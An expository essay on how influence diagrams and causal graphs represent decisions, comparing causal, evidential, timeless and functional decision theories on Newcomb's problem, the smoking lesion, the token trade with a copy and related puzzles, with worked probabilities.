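Their medical example shows that an arrow can also exist without a direct effect. A doctor recommends a drug or advises against it, and the patient then decides whether to take it. The recommendation can affect recovery only by changing whether the patient takes the drug. Even so, recovery may depend statistically on the recommendation among patients who made the same choice about the drug, for instance because a gene influences their response to both advice and treatment.

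Heckerman and Shachter give no probabilities, so suppose that half of all patients carry the gene. Carriers follow the doctor's advice, and 90% of them recover with the drug and 80% without it. The other patients never take the drug, and 40% of them recover. If the diagram leaves out the gene, its tables contain these figures:

| | Patients who take the drug | Recovery among takers | Recovery among non-takers | Recovery overall |
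|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor recommends it | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Doctor advises against it | 0% | No takers | 60% | 60% |

Among patients who do not take the drug, the recovery rate is 40% after a recommendation and 60% after advice against it. The diagram therefore needs an arrow from the recommendation to recovery, even though the recommendation harms nobody. The rate is lower after a recommendation because the carriers have moved out of the untreated group.

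The diagram still gives the doctor the right answer. Recommending the drug raises the overall recovery rate from 60% to 65%. This is the recommendation's true effect because the doctor's choice does not depend on the gene. Heckerman and Shachter therefore consider an ordinary influence diagram adequate for making decisions, although it does not represent causes reliably.

The same tables could be misleading for a different decision, such as whether to give patients the drug without asking them. Among patients who received a recommendation, those who took the drug recovered 50 percentage points more often than those who refused it. But only carriers took the drug, and it raises their recovery rate by just 10 points. The diagram correctly represents the effects of the recommendation because it was drawn for that decision.

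In a companion paper from the same year, *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, Heckerman and Shachter present this limited use of causation as an advantage. The doctor can choose well without a causal explanation for every correlation in the diagram. That seems right for a program with one fixed task, but anyone who later adds a new decision to the network has to recheck the arrows.

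### Canonical form

Heckerman and Shachter also describe a stricter kind of diagram, which they call canonical form. It has to satisfy two requirements:

- Every chance node that responds to a decision is downstream of a decision.
- Every chance node downstream of a decision is a deterministic function of its parents.

All the uncertainty then has to come from nodes that the decisions cannot affect, so the designer adds "mapping variables", each of which records how one variable would respond to others. In the medical example, one mapping variable classifies patients by their response to advice. A complier takes the drug only if the doctor recommends it, and a defier takes it only if the doctor advises against it. An always-taker takes it in either case, and a never-taker in neither. A second mapping variable records whether the patient would recover only with the drug, only without it, in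 either case or in neither.

```
               Gene
              /    \
             v      v
Response to advice   Response to drug
             |               |
             v               v
Advice --> Taken --------> Cured
```

The doctor's advice and the patient's response to advice determine whether the patient takes the drug. Whether the patient takes it, along with their response to it, determines whether they recover.

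The states in the table for the student deciding whether to study work the same way. For example, "she would pass only if she studied" is one value of a mapping variable from studying to passing. Canonical form therefore builds suitable Savage states into a network and makes the causal judgements behind them explicit.

It also requires more judgements than the decision itself does. In an ordinary network, a yes-or-no variable with a yes-or-no parent needs two probabilities, one for each value of the parent. Its mapping variable has four values and needs three independent probabilities. With five actions and three possible outcomes, the mapping variable could have 3⁵ = 243 values.

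The extra information matters for questions about what would have happened. Suppose that a carrier took the drug on the doctor's advice and recovered. Would this patient have recovered if the doctor had advised against it? Two different populations of 100 carriers fit the recovery rates of 90% with the drug and 80% without it:

| Carriers who would recover | If the drug hurts nobody | If the drug hurts 10 |
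|---|---|---|
| With or without the drug | 80 | 70 |
| Only with the drug | 10 | 20 |
| Only without the drug | 0 | 10 |
| In neither case | 10 | 0 |

Ninety carriers recover on the drug in both populations. Of those 90, 80 (89%) would have recovered without it in the first population, compared with 70 (78%) in the second. An ordinary influence diagram is the same for both populations, so it can't be used to calculate these percentages. The doctor's decision is also the same, because expected utility uses only the recovery rates under each recommendation. CDT therefore does not need canonical form to choose an action, although some philosophical versions of CDT rely on counterfactuals.

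### Causal influence diagrams

Researchers define "causal influence diagram" in two different ways. Heckerman and Shachter introduced the term in a 1994 paper, *A Decision-Based View of Causality*. Under their definition, a decision can change a variable only if it also changes at least one of the variable's parents. This condition concerns only the influence of decisions, so an arrow between two variables that no decision affects need not be causal.

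Everitt and his co-authors require every arrow to represent causation. They acknowledge in a footnote to their 2019 paper that earlier work often used a weaker condition, which applied only to variables downstream of decisions.

The umbrella problem shows the difference. In a similar example about choosing a holiday activity, Shachter reverses the arrow from weather to forecast. Doing the same here gives a network with a 41% chance of a bad forecast, a 66% chance of rain after a bad forecast, and a 5% chance of rain after a good one. The solution procedure produces the same scores as before. Heckerman and Shachter's definition allows the reversed arrow because the umbrella affects neither the weather nor the forecast, but Everitt and colleagues' definition excludes it because forecasts do not cause rain.

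The stricter definition is useful for questions about changes the agent does not make. In one example from the 2021 paper, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. An applicant's race influences which high school they attended, and the school influences their education and therefore their grades. The model's inputs include the school but not race. Everitt and colleagues ask whether the best predictions would change if an applicant's race were different. Answering this requires intervening on a variable upstream of the decision, so the upstream arrows have to be causal too. They conclude that the best predictor may respond to race through the school, and that removing the school from its inputs would prevent this.

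Neither definition by itself commits an agent to CDT. Heckerman and Shachter's definition requires the network to include every influence of the decision, but it allows superfluous arrows. In the lesion story, a designer could still draw an arrow from Smoke to Cancer and give it the probabilities EDT uses. Everitt and colleagues' definition excludes that arrow, because smoking does not cause cancer in the story. But an EDT agent can also use a network with the right arrows, because conditioning and intervention give the same scores if the agent's policy depends only on what it observes.

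### Starting from decisions instead of causes

Pearl starts with a causal graph and uses it to work out the effects of actions, whereas Heckerman and Shachter start with the agent's decisions and use them to define causation. In their 1995 paper, they object that Pearl takes for granted the idea of an intervention that sets one variable and affects others only through it. Suppose somebody makes a person wealthy by giving them money, but tells them it is stolen. If the person dislikes having stolen money, the gift affects their happiness directly as well as through their wealth, so it does not count as setting wealth alone. Recognizing this requires already knowing something about causes.

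Their alternative is to ask whether a variable would be the same whatever the agent decided. A set of variables causes x, relative to the available decisions, if the decisions cannot change x while those variables stay fixed, and no smaller set meets this condition. In the medical example, taking the drug is a cause of recovery relative to the doctor's recommendation. The gene causes nothing relative to that decision, because the recommendation cannot change it. If gene therapy were also available, the gene could be a cause.

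The 2010 chapter uses this approach to define Pearl's do operation. It treats do(x) as a decision with one option for each value of x and another that leaves x alone. The decision must affect other variables only through x. In the chapter's example, a software upgrade intended only to fix bugs may also introduce new ones, so it is not a clean intervention on the old bugs.

On this approach, an ordinary decision network makes a causal assumption that the decision can affect only what is downstream of it, though the arrows between chance nodes may represent mere correlations. In the umbrella diagram, the missing arrow from Umbrella to Weather represents the judgement that taking an umbrella does not cause rain.

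Heckerman and Shachter prove that a variable which is unresponsive to a decision is also statistically independent of it. Their proof assumes that observing the decision gives no information about the state of the world. This is reasonable for a doctor whose advice has no connection with the patient's genes. But an EDT agent would reject the assumption in the smoking lesion problem, because smoking may be evidence of the lesion even though the lesion does not respond to the decision to smoke.

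Their 1994 paper includes a diagram for a version of the lesion case in which a gene influences cancer and smoking is a decision with no arrow from the gene. Any arrow into a decision node is an information arc, so adding one from the gene would mean that the smoker knows whether they have it, which is not the EDT agent's view. Standard notation therefore cannot show an unobserved cause of a decision, and drawing Smoke as a decision node already removes the arrow that CDT would cut.

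## Adding a predictor, a copy or a hidden common cause

A standard decision network cannot show an unobserved cause of the agent's choice, such as the agent's disposition in Newcomb's problem. A designer can leave the disposition out, replace it with a non-causal arrow, or include it and break the usual rules for decision nodes. The resulting graphs do not all lead to the same choice.

### Newcomb's problem drawn three ways

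The simplest graph treats the prediction as a chance node that the agent cannot observe:

```
Choice ------> Money <------ Prediction
```

Nothing in the network connects Choice with Prediction, so the opaque box has the same chance q of being full for either action. The standard procedure therefore scores two-boxing $1,000 higher, and the program takes both boxes. The calculation doesn't use the predictor's 99% accuracy, because none of the network's tables can include it.

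A designer who wants to include the accuracy can add an arrow from the choice to the prediction:

```
Choice ------> Prediction
   |               |
   +---> Money <---+
```

The table for Prediction now gives a 99% chance of a full box after one-boxing and a 1% chance after two-boxing. The same program, unchanged, scores one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. Poole and Mackworth's rules allow this graph, but Everitt and colleagues' definition of a causal influence diagram excludes it, because the predictor acted before the agent chose. Reversing the arrow would not solve this, because changing the prediction would not change the decision either, as MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*.

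The remaining option is to draw the hidden cause:

```
        Disposition
         /       \
        v         v
     Choice    Prediction
        \         /
         v       v
           Money
```

This is not a legal decision network, because the arrow into Choice would be an information arc. It works only as an ordinary Bayesian network, in which Choice has a probability table like any other node. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be disposed to take one box or both, it always acts on its disposition, and the predictor detects that disposition 99% of the time. Conditioning on the choice gives an expected payoff of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

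Applying do(a) cuts the arrow from Disposition to Choice. The chance of a full box is then 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5 for either action, so the scores are:

do(one box): 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

do(both boxes): 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

| Graph | Calculation | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link between choice and prediction, q = 0.5 | Conditioning or do(a) | $500,000 | $501,000 |
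| Arrow from choice to prediction | Conditioning or do(a) | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Hidden disposition | Conditioning | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Hidden disposition | do(a) | $500,000 | $501,000 |

In the two legal networks, Choice has no parents, so conditioning and do(a) agree. The designer determines whether the program takes one box by including or omitting the arrow to the prediction. CDT and EDT can disagree only in the graph with the hidden disposition. If a program built on a decision network takes one box, we therefore have evidence about how someone drew the network, but little about the solver.

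Soares and Fallenstein's claim that decision networks implicitly use CDT is partly right, since it holds when the designer lets only causal arrows leave the decision node.

### Choices seen from inside and outside

Pearl is the best-known defender of cutting the arrow. *Causation and Decision Theory* (Pearl, 2021) bases expected utility on do(X = x) and rejects ordinary conditioning, because conditioning would lead patients to avoid the doctor to lower the probability that they are seriously ill. An onlooker who sees somebody in a waiting room has reason to think that person may be ill, but that gives the patient no reason to stay at home. *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects* (Pearl, 2013), a chapter in his book on causality, compares the status of actions and observations in probability theory and decision analysis.

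*Decision Making via Graphical Models*, a chapter on human reasoning, relates this difference to the decider's point of view. Someone deciding whether to wear a sweater usually regards the choice as free, while an observer can explain it by the temperature outside. The chapter suggests that Newcomb's problem is difficult because these two views are incompatible. People who regard their choice as free of causes should take both boxes, and people who regard it as the effect of an earlier self, whom the predictor could study, should take one. The argument for taking one box is open to dispute, because a CDT agent can accept that its choice has causes and still ignore them when it compares its options.

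Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed a similar diagnosis in 1994. On their account, causal and evidential decision theorists should both use conditional probabilities, and they disagree only about whether the agent's act counts as an intervention. The blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* raises three objections.

An intervention, in the technical sense, requires a cause of the act that is independent of the act's other causes in the graph. If an agent's disposition completely determines its choice, no such cause exists. A robot whose program determines what it does still has to make decisions, so a decision theory should not require its actions to have an independent cause.

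Another objection concerns agents that sometimes act against their disposition. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles occasionally make it take one box. These fluctuations are interventions in the technical sense, but the agent does not control them, so it would be odd for it to judge one-boxing by what happens in those cases.

The third objection, which the post credits to a 2017 paper by Stern, applies when the agent is unsure of the probabilities in its own causal model. Say that it considers two hypotheses about smoking and cancer equally likely:

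| | Chance that the agent intervenes to smoke | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 10% | 10% |

Under each hypothesis, the intervention and cancer are independent. The agent's overall probability of cancer is 50%. But if it conditions on having intervened to smoke, its confidence in Hypothesis 1 rises to 90%, and its probability of cancer becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. An agent that evaluated smoking this way would avoid it even though smoking does not cause cancer under either hypothesis, which is the mistake CDT is supposed to prevent.

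The remedy is essentially Lewis's version of CDT, with the scores under the two hypotheses weighted by the agent's current probabilities, 50% each. In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses are that the box is full and that it is empty. Two-boxing is $1,000 better under both, even if the agent uses ordinary conditioning within each. The post concludes that CDT does not need the concept of an intervention. A program also avoids the error if it deletes the arrows into its action node and leaves the weights of the hypotheses unchanged.

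### Spohn's reflexive graphs

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defended two-boxing from 1976 but later changed his mind. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) argues that causal decision theorists should take one box without giving up CDT. To show this, he draws the decision and the act as separate nodes.

He introduces it with Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle. A scientist offers a person $10,000 to intend, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention at midnight, and the money depends only on the scan. By noon the person has no reason to drink, and anyone who can foresee this seems unable to form the intention.

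Spohn draws a node for the decision, made before midnight, with one arrow to the scan and another to the act of drinking. Deciding to drink brings both the money and the sickness, so it is the better decision. The person should carry it out the next day without reconsidering. If the graph had a node for the act but none for the decision, drinking would bring only the sickness.

His graph for Newcomb's problem has the same structure:

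```
         Decision
         /      \
        v        v
      Act     Prediction
        \        /
         v      v
          Money
```

Spohn calls this a reflexive decision graph, because the agent's model includes its own decision situation. It looks like the graph with a hidden disposition, but the agent sets the top node. If the act always follows the decision and the predictor is 99% accurate, deciding to one-box is worth $990,000 and deciding to two-box $11,000. Every arrow represents causation, so this is a CDT calculation.

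Spohn then removes the Decision node to get back to an ordinary graph. This removes the common cause of Act and Prediction, so he adds an arrow from Act to Prediction to preserve their connection. He calls it a "shadow arrow", and it doesn't mean that the act influences the past. The result is the legal network in which the agent takes one box, which Spohn can defend without appealing to EDT.

Spohn's position differs from EDT in cases like the smoking lesion. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he advises people who want to smoke to do so, as other causal theorists do. He changes his advice if the desire causes cancer by some route other than smoking. The decision situation is then the common cause of smoking and cancer, and a rational person should not have the desire.

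The argument therefore depends on whether the predictor responds to the decision itself or to an earlier cause of the decision. The philosopher Ellery Eells had drawn a graph in which an earlier factor influences both the prediction and the decision. Spohn agrees that two-boxing is rational if that graph is correct.

An obvious objection is that the agent in Newcomb's problem starts deliberating only when it is standing in front of the boxes, after the prediction. Spohn answers that a rational agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating, just as someone can believe that there are no polar bears in Africa before ever thinking about the question. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

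One-boxing seems less strange for a deterministic program, whose code may have settled its choice before the predictor examined it. But this only shows that the code influenced the prediction. A two-boxer can reply that the program is choosing now, and that its code, like the prediction, is a fixed fact about the past.

### Where to put the policy

Barnett's philosophy thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, presents a similar theory, called policy-based CDT, with a simpler node. The node's values are policies of the form "be the kind of agent that takes action a in this problem", and the act follows the chosen policy with probability 1. Policy-based CDT uses the same graph of Newcomb's problem as ordinary CDT, but it sets the policy instead of the act, and so recommends taking one box. Barnett believes this theory is equivalent to Spohn's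 but more transparent, because the values of Spohn's decision node are whole decision situations.

It is not always clear which physical thing the policy node represents. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who has a copy of an agent's original source code. The researcher can release a virus that would cost the researcher and the agent $150 each unless the agent pays the researcher $100, but will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. After the researcher gets the code, the agent has a chance to modify itself so that it will never pay.

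Suppose a CDT agent thinks the virus will come with probability p. It treats p as fixed, so it expects to lose $150p if it modifies itself and $100p if it doesn't. It therefore doesn't modify itself and remains open to blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a causal agent choosing a policy would make the same mistake, because the researcher's copy no longer depends on the agent. Barnett replies that the policy node should stand for the *original* source code, which influences both the copy and the agent's later behavior. Setting that node to "never pay" prevents the blackmail.

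Barnett proposes that the node should represent the earliest physical system that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. Without such a limit, an agent in a deterministic universe could treat the universe's initial state as its policy, since that state determines everything it will do. The two sides agree about the order of events and what causes what, but disagree about how far back in time the thing the agent is choosing can be.

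### A copy of the agent

A copy raises the same difficulty without a predictor. In Minding Our Way, Soares describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma called the token trade. Two players in separate rooms each hold a token that is worth $100 to its holder and $200 to the other player. Each decides, without communicating, whether to give the token away. One player's payoffs are:

| | Other player gives | Other player keeps |
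|---|---|---|
| Give | $200 | $0 |
| Keep | $300 | $100 |

If the other player gives with probability p, CDT scores the actions as follows:

CDT, give: 200p

CDT, keep: 300p + 100(1 − p) = 200p + 100

Keeping the token is always $100 better. Suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent, in an identical situation. The CDT procedure overwrites the agent's own action node and leaves the copy's node as it was, so the scores do not change. The agent and its copy both keep their tokens and receive $100 each.

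An EDT agent conditions on its action. If it gives, its copy certainly gives too, and if it keeps, its copy keeps:

EDT, give: $200

EDT, keep: $100

Two EDT agents therefore trade and receive $200 each. The copy doesn't have to be exact. If the other player matches the agent's choice with probability m, whether the agent gives or keeps, then giving has an expected payoff of 200m and keeping has an expected payoff of 100m + 300(1 − m) = 300 − 200m. EDT recommends giving when m is above 75%. This is far above the 50.05% accuracy EDT requires for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because the gain from a match is much smaller relative to the gain from acting selfishly.

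A decision network can give either answer, depending on how its arrows are drawn. The program keeps its token if no arrow connects the players' decisions, but gives it away if an arrow runs from its decision to the copy's.

### A node for the computation

Spohn's decision node may not be enough if the other player is a separately built machine that happens to run the same program. The LessWrong essay *Decision theory* compares agents that set their action, their physical "innards", or the output of the abstract computation they carry out. Setting the innards leads to one-boxing when the predictor has scanned the agent's brain. But in a prisoner's dilemma against an unconnected machine, one player's innards have no physical effect on the other's choice, and only the abstract computation links the two players.

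Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2010, uses this link. Alex Altair's *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* adds TDT to EDT and CDT as a third way of preparing a network for the same expected-utility calculation:

| Theory | What happens to the network before the calculation |
|---|---|
| EDT | Nothing |
| CDT | Delete the arrows into the decision node |
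| TDT | Add a node for the result of the agent's computation, with an arrow to every place where that computation runs. Treat it as the decision node and delete any arrows into it |

To show why a network might need a node for a computation, Altair imagines Mayan engineers and Chinese mapmakers who have independently built mechanical calculators. Both groups enter 758,439 × 990,452. Before anyone sees a result, the third digit on each machine is equally likely to be odd or even. If we know that both machines multiply correctly and the Chinese one then shows an odd third digit, the Mayan one must show an odd digit too. But a network of physical causes still gives a 50% chance that the Mayan digit is odd, because nothing physical connects the two results once the states of the machines are known. Adding a node for the product, with an arrow to each display, corrects this.

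In the token trade, let r be the probability that the other player runs the same computation as the agent. Otherwise, let the other player give with probability c, whatever the agent does. With Altair's network and Soares's payoffs, TDT scores the actions as follows:

TDT, give: 200r + 200(1 − r)c

TDT, keep: 100 + 200(1 − r)c

The term containing c is the same in both lines, so the agent gives its token if r is above 50%, however generous other kinds of player are. Against a player who would give regardless, r is zero, so the agent keeps its token.

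TDT also differs from EDT in the smoking lesion problem. The lesion does not result from the agent's computation, so the added node has no arrow to the lesion, and the TDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does.

The main difficulty is deciding where the arrows from the new node should go. Altair acknowledges that no algorithm yet places them or supplies the probabilities. A reader's comment on *Decision theory* shows why a predictor's track record is not enough to place them. The commenter imagines a predictor that looks only at a dot on the agent's forehead. Everyone with a red dot has had a brain defect that makes them say "one box" to every question, and everyone with a blue dot has had a working brain and taken both boxes. This predictor has a perfect record, but its forecast does not come from the agent's computation, so a TDT network needs no arrow from that computation to the prediction,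 and the agent takes both boxes. The designer therefore has to know how the predictor works as well as how often it is right.

### Nodes for how each variable is set

MacDermott and colleagues use one kind of graph for all these theories. They give every ordinary variable an extra parent, called its mechanism, whose value determines the variable's probability table. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, which amounts to its policy when there is only one decision. A graph of this kind is a mechanised causal graph. For Newcomb's problem, leaving out the mechanism for Money, it looks like this:

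```
Decision rule ----> Prediction mechanism
      |                      |
      v                      v
  Decision               Prediction
      |                      |
      +------> Money <-------+
```

The arrow between the mechanisms represents the predictor's knowledge of the agent, so the graph does not need a separate node for the agent's disposition. The graph also avoids the notation problem of ordinary decision networks. Decision has a probability distribution, and dashed arrows show what the agent observes, so a solid arrow into Decision does not mean that the agent has observed anything.

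The theories perform different operations on this graph. EDT conditions on Decision, which gives information about the decision rule and therefore about the prediction, so the agent takes one box. CDT sets Decision, which cuts the arrow from the decision rule, so the agent takes both boxes. Functional decision theory (FDT), a successor to TDT, sets the decision rule itself, and the agent takes one box because the rule influences both the decision and the prediction.

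EDT and FDT agents choose differently in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million if it expects the agent to take one box *upon seeing the million*. An EDT agent that sees the million has already conditioned on it, so its choice gives no further evidence about the contents and it takes both boxes. A CDT agent also takes both. With a 99% accurate predictor, EDT and CDT agents nearly always find the box empty, and they win $11,000 on average. An agent that takes one box when it sees the million, as FDT recommends, and both when it does not, wins an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

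FDT reaches this policy because it scores whole decision rules without conditioning on what the agent has seen. MacDermott and colleagues call such theories "updateless" and theories that condition on observations "updateful". They point out that an EDT or CDT agent would commit in advance to taking one box if it could, because of the same expected gain.

The graph also helps to state this problem consistently. If the predictor forecast the act itself, and the agent followed the rule "take one box only if the million is absent", every forecast would be wrong, however accurate the predictor was supposed to be. The graph would also contain a loop, because the prediction would depend on the decision and the decision would depend on the observed prediction. Making the prediction depend on the decision rule instead removes the loop.

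In a dilemma against a copy, setting the decision rule is not enough to produce cooperation. In a graph of physical causes, the shared source code has arrows to both players' rules, but changing one player's rule does not change the other's. An updateless form of CDT therefore keeps its token instead of cooperating. FDT uses a "logical" graph, in which an arrow runs from the agent's rule to its copy's rule because the same code must produce the same rule. Barnett's placement of the policy seems to offer a causal alternative, because if the policy node stands for the shared source code, setting it changes both players' behavior.

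MacDermott and colleagues combine the choice between updateful and updateless theories with the choice between conditioning, causal intervention and logical intervention. This gives six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Token trade with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Give |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Keep |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Give |
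| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Give |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Keep |
| FDT | One box | One box | Give |

One-boxing in the original problem is weak evidence that a system follows EDT, because every theory in the table except CDT recommends it. Even all three problems together cannot distinguish EDT from updateful FDT, or updateless EDT from FDT.

The theories also need different information. EDT needs only a record of what similar agents chose and received when they faced the problem. CDT needs an experiment that assigns actions to agents at random, in a way the predictor cannot foresee. Updateless CDT needs the same experiment, but with decision rules assigned instead of actions. FDT needs information about what would happen if every instance of some source code compiled into a different rule, and MacDermott and colleagues write that nobody can yet say how an agent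 would find this out, even in principle. They suggest updateless EDT as a probably adequate substitute, because it needs only observations and seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers consider doubtful, such as the smoking lesion.

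## What the agent knows about its own choice

CDT and EDT disagree about the smoking lesion because the agent cannot observe whether it has the lesion, which causes both smoking and cancer. Several writers have argued that an agent usually knows enough about itself to remove the disagreement. If they are right, a system could score its options with P(outcome | action) and still make the choices that CDT recommends.

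### A desire the agent can feel

The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT in this way in 1982. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire for a cigarette, which they can feel before they choose. The desire (Eells's "tickle") already tells them that they may have the lesion, and lighting the cigarette tells them nothing more. This argument is the tickle defense. The philosopher Olav Benjamin Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, places the tickle on the path from the gene to smoking:

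```
Lesion ----> Desire ----> Smoke
   |
   +-------> Cancer
```

To add this node to the earlier figures, say that 87.5% of people with the lesion have the desire, compared with 12.5% of the others. Of those who have the desire, 90% smoke, and of those who do not, 10% smoke. As before, 80% of people with the lesion and 20% of the others then smoke. The 10,000 people divide as follows:

| | People | With the lesion | Cancer rate |
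|---|---|---|---|
| Desire, smokes | 2,475 | 1,575 | 32.2% |
| Desire, abstains | 275 | 175 | 32.2% |
| No desire, smokes | 725 | 25 | 2.7% |
| No desire, abstains | 6,525 | 225 | 2.7% |

An EDT agent that feels the desire conditions on it:

EDT, smoke: 10 − 0.322 × 1,000 = −312

EDT, abstain: 0 − 0.322 × 1,000 = −322

The agent smokes, and a CDT agent that feels the desire gets the same two scores. Smokers as a whole have a cancer rate of 25.5%, compared with 3.9% for non-smokers, so an EDT agent that has no access to its desire still abstains.

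The defense works only if the agent's self-knowledge is very accurate. Suppose the agent has only an impression of whether it has the desire, and the impression is right 95% of the time. Among people with the impression of a desire, smokers have a cancer rate of 31.7% and non-smokers 15.8%, because abstaining suggests that the impression was wrong. Under EDT, smoking scores −307 and abstaining −158, so the agent abstains. Under CDT, the scores are −276 and −286, so it smokes. With these figures, an EDT agent with the impression of a desire will smoke only if the impression is right at least about 99.85% of the time.

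The same kind of self-knowledge changes EDT's advice in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor detects the agent's disposition with 99% accuracy, and the agent can observe that disposition too. If it finds that it is disposed to take one box, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full whatever it does next. Taking one box then has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $991,000, so EDT recommends taking both. Similarly, an option passes Jeffrey's 1983 test of *ratifiability* if it still looks best once the agent takes for granted that it has decided on it. Only two-boxing passes. As Vassend notes, many defenders of EDT think CDT is wrong about Newcomb's problem, so they would not welcome this result.

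### Knowing one's own beliefs

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed a more general argument, which he reviews in *CDT=EDT=UDT*. In his Bayesian network, the agent's beliefs take the place of the desire:

```
World ----> Observations ----> Beliefs ----> Action
  |                                            |
  +----------------> Outcome <-----------------+
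```

The state of the world can influence the action only through the agent's beliefs, b. If the agent knows b, the action gives it no further evidence about the world. The proof for decision networks then applies with b in place of the observations e:

P(o | a, b) = P(o | do(a), b)

The argument needs three assumptions:

- The agent knows its own beliefs accurately.
- The action has no other parents, apart from randomness that is independent of everything upstream.
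- Every action has a positive probability, given those beliefs.

*Mixed strategy ratifiability implies CDT=EDT* (Demski, 2018) uses the second assumption. The agent chooses a mixed strategy, meaning a probability for each action, and a random device then picks the action. If the chosen strategy is the action's only parent, the same strategies are ratifiable under CDT and EDT. Demski called this the hardest of his assumptions to swallow, because the randomization has to control for every other influence on the action.

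He satisfied the third assumption by having the agent occasionally try each action at random. A commenter on *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, similarly suggests adding random noise to the actions and letting it shrink to zero. The commenter thinks the result probably doesn't depend on how one adds the noise.

EDT's recommendation can depend on whether the noise in people's choices is independent of the lesion. Suppose everybody with the desire smokes, except for rare slips. If people with and without the lesion slip equally often, those who abstain have the same 32.2% cancer rate as those who smoke. If people without the lesion slip ten times as often, those who abstain have a cancer rate of 8.3%, however rare the slips are. EDT then scores abstaining at −83 and smoking at −312. The third assumption is therefore of little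 use without the second.

### Predictors with information the agent lacks

Demski described an exception in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between MIRI researchers and two philosophers at the funder Open Philanthropy. An EDT agent will learn to take one box if the predictor can forecast the agent's action better than the agent can. If the predictor's forecasts are no better than the agent's own, the agent will learn to take both boxes, because its self-knowledge accounts for the whole correlation between its action and the prediction.

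"Better" here has to mean having information that the agent lacks, and a higher success rate is not enough. Suppose the agent knows that it will take one box with probability 90% and leave the rest to a random number generator. Two predictors could face it:

| | Share of forecasts that are right | EDT, one box | EDT, both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the 90% figure and always forecasts one-boxing | 90% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
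| Has partial access to the generator and is right 70% of the time for either choice | 70% | $700,000 | $301,000 |

The EDT agent takes both boxes against the more successful predictor, because that predictor fills the opaque box whatever the generator produces. The agent takes only the opaque box against the less successful predictor, because the agent's action is evidence about that predictor's forecast, which the agent could not have worked out from what it knew.

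Demski added that a CDT agent that learned about causes by experiment might also one-box against a predictor who knew more than it, because its experiments would never show that its choice had no effect on the boxes. He acknowledged that the assumptions behind this are contentious. A CDT agent that already knew the order of events would not need the experiments.

### Why Demski abandoned the argument

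Demski changed his mind after working on cases where an action must have probability zero. In his version of the transparent Newcomb problem, the small box contains $100 and the large one $1,000. A perfect predictor first simulates the agent facing two full boxes. The real agent sees both boxes full only if the simulated agent takes just the large box.

A real agent that sees the large box full is therefore certain to leave the small one, so P(takes both | large box full) is zero. Random exploration does not change this, because the predictor foresees that too. An agent that learns from experience never sees a full box and then takes both, so it could keep believing almost anything about what would happen if it did. Demski showed that such an agent could choose either option, depending on its initial beliefs.

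He attributed the problem to how his network treats observations. Conditioning on "the large box is full" means accepting it as true. But the simulated agent also sees full boxes, so an agent facing two full boxes should be unsure whether it is in the simulation, and his network can't represent that uncertainty.

Demski turned instead to a framework in which the agent has beliefs about which instance of itself it is, and proposed that CDT, EDT and updateless decision theory converge in this framework. He later added a correction to the post, accepting that the three approaches differ in how well they coordinate an agent's separate choices. In a note at the top, he now says, without giving a reason, that he no longer endorses the direction he advocated in the post, though he stands by most of its specific observations.

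None of this refutes the equation for agents that meet its assumptions. The transparent boxes violate the third one.

### What EDT may use as evidence

Christiano argues for a similar agreement between the theories. He considers the objection that good decisions depend on distinguishing correlation from causation, and that EDT takes no account of causes. He answers that a causal diagram implies many facts about which variables are independent given others, and that an EDT agent needs only these facts. On his account, EDT and CDT agree if the agent's beliefs fit the independences in the causal diagram and the agent conditions on making the decision *after receiving its particular inputs*.

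Ilya Shpitser, a researcher in causal inference, rejects this defense. He holds that no textbook definition of EDT lets it use anything except the observed joint distribution, and that anyone who brings in confounders or do(a) has switched to CDT. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, EDT as he understands it would withhold the drug because treated patients die more often. In the comments on Christiano's post, he adds that A → B → C and A ← B ← C represent the same statistical beliefs but opposite causal claims.

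Jensen and Nielsen describe two mildew networks that have the same joint distribution but differ on whether spraying helps the crop. Christiano argues that the agent's own decision belongs in the diagram. When an arrow from the farmer's decision to mildew is added to both networks, their joint distributions differ, because the crop depends on the decision in only one of them. An EDT farmer who believes that network's distribution will spray, without having to reason about causes.

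The reply is sound, but it doesn't explain where the farmer got that distribution. A farmer who has never sprayed has no record of sprayed fields, and the obvious reason to expect better crops there is the causal belief that spraying prevents mildew. Other commenters argue over whether the inputs to a decision are already causal knowledge. One answers that every decision theory has to let the agent know its inputs. That seems right for inputs the agent can observe, but an agent cannot condition on an influence it cannot detect, as in the example of the unreliable impression of a desire.

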